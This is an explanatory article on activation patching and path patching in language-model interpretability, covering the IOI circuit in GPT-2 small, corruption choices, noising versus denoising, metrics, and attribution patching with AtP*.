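# Activation patching in language models and how its methods were standardized, 2023 to 2024

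## How activation patching and path patching work

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. A network's activations are the internal values, either single numbers or vectors, that it computes while processing an input. A researcher copies some activations from a run on one input into a run on a second input and checks whether the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of trained networks produce their behaviour, and researchers apply it mostly to language models.

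### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. MLP layers, which are small neural networks, process each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head "attends" to the key's position and the more of that position's value vector it brings over. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary and determine how likely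 each token is to come next.

GPT-2 small, the model in many of the experiments below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's output without replacing the others. The replacement then affects every later layer, since each takes the altered sum as input.

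### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a pair of prompts about landmarks:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations of the components under study.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output, which should now favour "Rome".
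3. **Patched run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

If the third run yields "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. The experiment can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and call for a city, so a component that encodes only those features has much the same activation in each run, and patching it has almost no effect. To map a whole model, the researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, one at a time.

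Few patches flip the answer outright, so the experiment needs a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

Zhang and Nanda normalize it against the two unpatched runs:

patching effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean performance, and 1 means it restored all of it. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises it to −2 has an effect of 2/8, or 0.25. The value falls below 0 if a patch pushes the model further towards "Rome", and exceeds 1 if it overshoots the clean run.

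Activation patching works in two directions. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define denoising as copying clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, and noising as copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. The two directions can give different results for the same component.

### Where the method came from, and its many names

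Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the idea from causal inference to language models. In their analogy, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their health. The drug therefore has a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" leads a GPT-2 model to give "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, the researchers kept the "nurse" prompt but set that neuron to the value it takes under "man", which would now be called a patch. They applied the same approach to attention on a set of pronoun sentences and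 found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether the model BERT follows a particular algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm works out how two words relate (every pug is a dog), then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stored that relation in some vector, swapping the vector between two examples should change BERT's answer exactly as the algorithm predicts. They called the swap an interchange intervention and ran about 7 million of them at one location. The predictions held throughout several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples.

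Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In this method, the corrupted run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single clean state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, raised it by an average of 8.7 points.

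Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as terms in use for activation patching. They advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for the noise method and others for any denoising. Experimental settings also varied. Vig and colleagues swapped a word and compared a ratio of probabilities, while Meng and colleagues added noise and tracked the probability of one answer. When two such studies pointed to different components, a reader could not tell whether the disagreement came from the models or only from the measurements. Zhang and Nanda found little consensus on these details as late as 2023 and warned that published findings might depend on them.

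### The circuit for indirect object identification

The standard test case for these methods is indirect object identification (IOI). It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

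A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections, that does roughly this. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

| Class of head | Number | What it does in the example |
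|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first one and signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", matches that record and so supplies the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last word, picks up the signal and turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
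| Name Mover | 3 | At the last word, attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attends to names as the Name Movers do, but lowers their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Contributes little in normal runs, and takes over if the Name Movers fail |

Separate experiments support the labels. When the researchers fed a name through the Name Movers' weights, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They tested the S-Inhibition heads with ordinary activation patching. Copying in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Copying in outputs from sentences with the two names' positions swapped lowered it to −0.99. So the heads mainly transmit the position where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent the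 name itself.

Wang and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the whole circuit by knocking out every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The remaining circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, which means it recovered 87% of the model's performance. To test minimality, they showed that each head in the circuit changes the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference once a suitable set of other heads is knocked out.

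The circuit did worse on completeness, which the researchers tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly all of the original 3.56, so the full model must have other ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete circuit did, which is good reason not to read 87% as the share of the mechanism the researchers understood. The circuit also keeps the MLP layers without explaining them, and removing every MLP layer after the first makes GPT-2 small fail at the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, a 2024 paper, adds that Wang and colleagues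 defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by removing whole heads, and that the score depends heavily on such choices.

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about the subject, whose name was already repeated, had no such effect.

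### Path patching, step by step

A list of important heads does not show how they connect. If a researcher patches head 8.6, every later head that reads its output can change, and the final logit difference mixes all those routes together. Wang and colleagues therefore devised path patching, which lets a change in one component, the sender, reach only chosen receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The method takes four runs:

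1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt (for IOI, the same sentence with three unrelated names) and cache all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and cache all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted run. Freeze every other attention head at its cached clean output, and recompute the MLP layers and the normalization steps. Save the input that each receiver would now get.
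4. Run the clean prompt a last time, with the sender back to normal. Overwrite only the receivers' inputs with the saved values, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third run isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver. If they weren't frozen, the sender's change could alter a head in between, and the saved input would include that head's effect on the receiver. With them frozen, the change can travel only along the residual stream and through MLP layers, so "direct" here means that the path doesn't pass through another head, though it may pass through an MLP. The fourth run lets the later heads respond again, which shows how much the altered input affects the answer.

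Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards. They started with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They called the first group Name Movers and the second Negative Name Movers. Using the Name Movers' queries as receivers, they then identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which they called S-Inhibition heads. Patching into the values of those heads identified the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and patching into the keys of the Induction heads identified the Previous Token heads. The researchers found the Backup heads by accident. When they knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, and repeating the first search showed which heads had compensated.

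Ordinary activation patching recovers much less of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on the IOI task, swapping a name to corrupt the prompt and measuring the logit difference. Three of the four S-Inhibition heads passed their detection threshold, but only one of the three Name Movers did. They concluded that finding the full circuit took both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

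### Mediation or adjustment

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which activation patching and path patching give different information. A sweep identifies two heads, A and a later head B, as important for an output C. A may affect C through B, or A may affect C directly while B takes A's signal as input and boosts or dampens it. Patching either head changes C either way, so these results don't distinguish between the two cases.

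Ordinary patching of heads A and B can give the same results whether A affects the output directly or only through other heads. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4, noising A reduces it to 0, and noising B reduces it to 2 (the numbers are invented). A might contribute nothing directly, with B passing on half of its signal and an unexamined head D passing on the other half. Or A might contribute 2 directly while B, responding to A, adds 2 more. If the network had no parts besides A and B, the effect sizes could show whether A acts only through B, because noising B would then remove all of A's influence.

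Path patching from A to C freezes B and D at their clean values. The logit difference stays at 4 if A works only through other heads, and falls to 2 if A connects to C directly. Another path patch, from A to B, confirms that B depends on A, which is true in both cases. The S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are an example of mediation, since they affect the answer mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend.

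### From single connections to whole hypotheses

Wang and colleagues tested one sender at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. A hypothesis is a set of paths claimed to matter for a behaviour. To test it, researchers send the original input along those paths and a different input along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

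The difficulty is that paths share components. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network so that each appearance is a separate copy:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, path patching puts the different input into x₃ alone. The average change in the model's output is called the "average unexplained effect". The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this effect to the change from replacing the input on every path.

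They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated text: after "A B … A", such a head raises the score of B. In the standard explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, so the induction head can look up what followed A last time. In a two-layer model without MLPs, tested on 100,000 passages of web text, this explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads contributed. The figure rose to 48.6% when the explanation also let the heads read tokens through first-layer heads at the same position, and to 55.2% when it let them match the last few tokens instead of one. The remaining errors clustered on words like "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. One of the two heads also promoted words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, and including this raised the figure to 73.5%. The standard explanation was correct but missed most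 of the behaviour, which a yes-or-no test would not have revealed.

A second experiment compared path patching with adding noise. Given "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number, GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 cut the share of numerical continuations from 88.1% to 82.5%, while giving it a different number left the share at 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the head helps detect that a number is present, regardless of which one. A number is still present after the swap, so path patching excludes such heads and picks out those that use the number's value.

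A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested inputs, but not that they are the only paths the model uses. For example, if ten identical components settle an answer by majority vote, any six of them explain it perfectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point to a weakness in the IOI study's faithfulness score. Because the score compares two averages, a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can look more accurate than it is. Their own measure takes the size of the error on each example before averaging.

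The meaning of "path patching" has also shifted since then. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term for replacing the activation along one connection and measuring the change in output. The search algorithm ACDC uses this form, working back from the output and discarding each connection whose effect falls below a threshold. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "total-effect" version that does not freeze the other components. Its scores include effects that pass through intermediate heads, so a high score between two heads does not establish that one feeds the other directly.

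## Choosing the prompts, the direction of the patch and the metric

Before running a patch, a researcher must decide how to corrupt the prompt, in which direction to copy activations and how to score the output. Zhang and Nanda tested how much these decisions matter by rerunning published experiments with different settings. Heimersheim and Nanda drew on their own experience to explain what a result does and does not imply.

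### Gaussian noise or a similar token

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing corrupts the prompt with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings. Symmetric token replacement instead swaps the key tokens for similar ones, keeping the number of tokens the same.

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise and with token replacement on factual recall. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts to revisit Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. At that token, they restored a window of five adjacent MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement, whichever metric they used. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with token replacement.

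Noise does not always exaggerate peaks, so a reader cannot discount older results by a fixed factor. When the same researchers patched GPT-J on addition and subtraction, token replacement gave a peak up to 4 times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

Results on the IOI task give some evidence of what goes wrong when prompts are corrupted with noise. On clean prompts, the Name Mover heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces another ordinary IOI sentence, with "John" as its answer, and the heads behave as before with the two names swapped. Adding noise to that token instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads, which normally direct the Name Movers. Under token replacement,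 this raised the normalized logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. Under noise it reached only 0.49, so the noise must have disturbed something else as well. Head 0.10, which normally helps by signalling the repeated name, appeared to harm performance under noise.

They call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model. Their results on a second task support the same conclusion. In that task, GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 45. Under all three metrics, token replacement identified head 8.11, which earlier and more elaborate studies had also found. Noise missed it under all three, and made head 6.1 look harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability.

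Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no similar token fits. Noise needs care because the result depends heavily on how much is added. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still produce the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

### Which tokens to change

On the IOI task, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement. Replacing the second "John" had revealed most of the S-Inhibition heads but only one Name Mover. Zhang and Nanda also tried keeping that token and replacing the two earlier names with random ones. Again measuring the logit difference, they detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no S-Inhibition heads.

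Much of this follows from the wording of the prompts. The second kind of corruption removes "Mary" from the prompt, so although restoring the S-Inhibition heads can redirect the Name Movers' attention, there is no "Mary" for them to attend to. Only a head whose stored output already carries the name can bring it back. Neither experiment is wrong, but researchers who ran only one would describe a different circuit from those who ran only the other.

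Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the IOI sentence and what each can trace:

| Corrupted version of "John and Mary … John" | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Alice … John" | One name | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | Which name repeats | The answer's identity and its position |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | The names trade places throughout | The answer's identity only, since its position stays the same |
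| "John and Mary … Alice" | No name repeats | Components that respond to the repetition |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | Every name | All components relevant to the task |

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, applies the same idea by corrupting one prompt in two ways. The clean prompt is "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption replaces "apple" with "ada", and the other replaces "a's" with "p's". Both change the correct answer from one to two, but the first traces information about the word, while the second traces information about the letter.

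### Noising, denoising and logic gates

The direction of the patch matters because components work together. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output.

Suppose first that C works only if A and B both do (C = A AND B). Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour. Denoising only one of them doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only C.

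Now suppose that either input is enough (C = A OR B). Noising A changes nothing, because B still has its clean value and keeps C working. Denoising either one restores the behaviour. Here denoising finds all three components and noising finds only C. (The guide's paragraph on OR circuits prints "denoising" twice where the logic requires "noising". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, state the case correctly.)

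A component's clean activation is necessary for a behaviour if noising the component breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if denoising the component restores it. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. Both terms apply only to the prompts in the experiment.

A component can be sufficient to restore the output even if it is only part of the circuit. In another invented example from the guide, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its activation from the clean run already includes the effects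 of the earlier components. Denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, and everything before it can stay corrupted.

Chen and colleagues say that most automated methods for finding circuits use only noising, and so recover OR gates partly or not at all. They propose searching in both directions and comparing the results. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, and those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates. Connections that appear under both belong to what they call ADDER gates, in which each input contributes separately. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, while the AND gates joined components with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates represent redundancy.

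When the circuits had the same number of connections, removing one found by searching in both directions damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined search had left out less. However, the circuit from the combined search reproduced the model's normal output no better. Sorting the connections also requires both searches to keep about the same number of them, or some ADDER connections are mislabeled.

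### Backup behaviour and patches that change nothing

The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit resemble an OR gate, since they take over when the Name Movers fail. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally suppress the model's top answer, suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

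Heimersheim and Nanda find that figure somewhat reassuring because the component's effect remains visible. If a component adds X to the right answer's logit and later parts of the model replace 0.7X when it fails, noising it still lowers the logit by 0.3X. A component that contributes 3 logits would appear to contribute only 0.9.

The 70% applies to whole layers, though, and other cases can be worse. Removing all three Name Movers, for example, caused only a 5% drop. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes and tested the models on general training text. The compensation was incomplete overall but varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head would make it look harmful.

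Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything takes over at all. They studied four language models judging statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (its clean value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement, as in an ordinary noising patch). They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

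contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well. A true backup would instead stay flat until the signal failed and then switch on. The slope was negative in 52 units. Such a unit opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the formula, all with negative slopes.

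If this explanation is right, the arithmetic of the hidden effect stays the same, but an OR gate does not describe those heads correctly, because a counterweight does not provide a second route to the answer. The evidence is strongest for the true-or-false task, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit the explanation.

A patch that changes nothing is weak evidence that the patched activation lacks the relevant information. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets beginners copy an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output does not change, they write, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". But the output could stay the same for other reasons. The activation may hold half of what the model needs, with the other half at another token, as in an AND circuit. It may hold a full copy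 of the information while a second copy of "Colosseum" keeps the answer at "Rome". Later components may also cancel most of the change. The result shows only that this activation alone was not enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues are more careful with successful patches, which they say do not establish that the information is stored only at that site.

### The metric

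Probability seems the natural way to score a patch, but it can hide components that hurt performance. Head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, is an example. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With the second name replaced, the corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no patch could have an effect below −0.03. The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which gives:

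- lowest possible effect: 0 − 0.03 = −0.03
- detection threshold: 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027
- effect of head 11.10: −0.022

The head cut the probability from 0.03 to about 0.008, a drop of nearly three quarters, but went undetected because the threshold required a drop to 0.003. Probability can't fall below zero, whereas the logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both negative heads. When the researchers replaced all three names, the corrupted probability fell to 0.0005 and probability detected neither head. The floor is a problem for denoising, the only direction they tested. Noising starts from the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of about 0.48, which can rise or fall.

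The metric also affects where a fact appears to be stored. In the GPT-2 XL experiment with token replacement, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the second metric showed a larger effect at the middle tokens.

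Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. The effect on probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Taking a difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of all names equally, which matter for producing a name but not for choosing between two.

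Their main warning is that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. In an invented example, the corrupted run gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and "John" 14, a difference of −4, while the clean run has a difference of 4. A patch that scrambles later computation might leave both names at 8. The difference rises to 0, which counts as restoring half of the clean performance, even though the logit for "Mary" has fallen. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

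Accuracy ignores any effect too small to change the top answer and gives all the credit to whichever component finally changes it, so it suits a final test better than a search for important components. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean one, and it counts deviations in both directions. That helps with negative components, because a circuit that omits them can otherwise appear to match or beat the full model while missing many of the helpful parts. But KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda regard negative components as an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

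Patching several layers together can also inflate a result. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, corrupting the prompts with noise and measuring probability, as Meng and colleagues had. The joint peak was 1.40 times higher for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. The layers may compute something together that none could alone, or restoring the window may block corrupted information from flowing between them. Either way, the peak should be attributed to the whole window, not just the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects seem small.

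### From exploration to confirmation

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend working from coarse to fine. A researcher first patches the residual stream at each layer and position, then individual heads and MLP layers, and finally uses path patching to see how the important parts connect. At this exploratory stage, the two prompts should differ as little as possible, and the researcher should compute several metrics, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits. Extra metrics take little compute once the model has run, and agreement among them strengthens a finding.

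The confirmatory stage tests the proposed circuit as a whole, so the prompts should vary everything it supposedly handles. The researcher noises every component outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter version that also replaces activations inside the circuit. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the path that should carry only "Nobel" receives activations from a prompt with "Nobel" followed by a random word, and the path that should carry only "Peace" receives them from a prompt with a random word followed by "Peace". The model should still answer "Prize" if the explanation is right, and do worse if either path carried anything else that mattered.

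Recent tools follow much of this advice. By default, the library *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit difference and discards prompt pairs of unequal length. It can also generate corrupted prompts by swapping tokens. Its first test of a circuit noises everything outside the circuit. Five more tests check, among other things, whether the circuit beats random ones of the same size and whether a fresh sample of data yields the same circuit. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) offers both noising and denoising for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and can flag patched activations that fall far outside the normal range.

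Research practice is less uniform. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses token replacement as one of its methods and cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid noise. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines noising and denoising to recover both kinds of gate. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still patches in the denoising direction and scores attention heads by the change in the right answer's probability. When that probability starts low, this score can miss a harmful head.

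## Searching large models with attribution patching and AtP*

Working from coarse to fine reduces the number of patches, but a full search at the finest level is often impractical because every patch needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). In *AtP\** (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted once per token. Patching all of them would take that many forward passes for a single pair of prompts. The researchers propose estimating every effect with much less compute, then patching only the components with the largest estimates.

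### A linear estimate of every patch

The estimate comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. Take one activation a in the corrupted run and hold everything else in that run fixed. The metric, for example the logit difference, is then a function f(a). Denoising replaces a_corrupted with a_clean, so its true effect is f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted). A first-order Taylor expansion treats f as a straight line near a_corrupted, which gives:

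f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇f(a_corrupted)

The gradient ∇f has one entry for each number in the activation, giving the rate at which the metric changes with that number. The estimate multiplies each entry by the change in the corresponding number and sums the results. For noising, the gradient comes from the clean run instead.

Attribution patching (AtP) is fast because one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a network is trained, yields the gradients for all activations at once. It therefore needs only two forward passes, which store the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda compares it with ordinary patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Ordinary patching takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation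 as four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much as two, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

Nanda did this work at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations, and finished the write-up after leaving. The post most likely dates from 2023, since it discusses the IOI study and causal scrubbing, both from the last months of 2022, and an excerpt, *How to Think About Activation Patching*, appeared on the forum LessWrong on June 4, 2023. In later papers, Kramár and colleagues date the post to 2022, while Heimersheim and Nanda date it to 2023.

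On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were close to the true effects for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. Normalization explains much of the error for the residual stream. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, so stretching the stream's vector doesn't change the layer's input. The gradient along the vector's own direction is therefore zero, and the estimate omits whatever part of the patch lies in that direction. That part is usually small for a single head but large when the patch replaces the entire stream.

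As a remedy, Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant. In a toy calculation by Kramár and colleagues, this helped when the clean and corrupted streams were of similar length or pointed more than 60 degrees apart, but it often hurt when they were close together.

### Saturation and the softmax correction

False negatives are the errors that matter most, because a component whose effect is greatly underestimated may never be patched, while an overestimate leads to only one wasted patch. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives, which they call saturation and cancellation.

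Saturation affects queries and keys. A head turns its query-key scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which makes the weights add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s measures its score against the others. Suppose, to invent an example, that s is 6 in the clean run and a noising patch lowers it to 0:

- true change in the weight: sigmoid(0) − sigmoid(6) = 0.500 − 0.998 ≈ −0.50
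- slope of the sigmoid at 6: about 0.0025
- estimated change: 0.0025 × (−6) ≈ −0.015

The head loses half of its attention to that token, but the estimate is more than 30 times too small because the curve is almost flat at the starting point.

The repair is to compute the softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for what follows it. For queries, the steps are:

1. Store the keys and attention weights from the clean run, and the queries from the corrupted run.
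2. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys and recompute the softmax. This gives the exact weights, w_patched, that each patched query would produce.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric L with respect to that weight, and add up the results over all positions k that the query can attend to:

estimate(query) = Σₖ (w_patched,k − w_clean,k) × ∂L/∂wₖ

In the invented example, step 2 gives the correct change of −0.50. Patching a key can alter the weights of every query at the same or a later position, so the estimate for a key sums the same expression over all those queries. Computing this sum directly would be slow on long prompts, but changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, which allows a shortcut. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

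### Cancellation and GradDrop

A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs, for example because of backup behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, it is off by only 10%, but the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

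GradDrop breaks up such cancellations by removing the gradient through one layer at a time. For each of the model's L layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recomputes the estimates for all components. It then combines the absolute values:

estimate(n) = (1/(L − 1)) × Σ_ℓ |estimate of n with layer ℓ dropped|

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component does move up the ranking.

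GradDrop needs up to L extra backward passes, or about half that if intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues checked the three largest neuron errors that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

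AtP* is attribution patching with both the softmax correction and GradDrop.

### Checking the estimates with real patches

After ranking the components by their estimates, researchers patch them for real, starting from the top. This verification exposes false positives but not components that the ranking placed too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore offer a statistical test that bounds how large a missed effect could be:

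1. Choose many random sets of components, each component having a small chance of being included (they used 1% or 3%). Patch each set all at once and record the effect.
2. For each component, compare the average effect of the sets that contain it with the average of those that don't.
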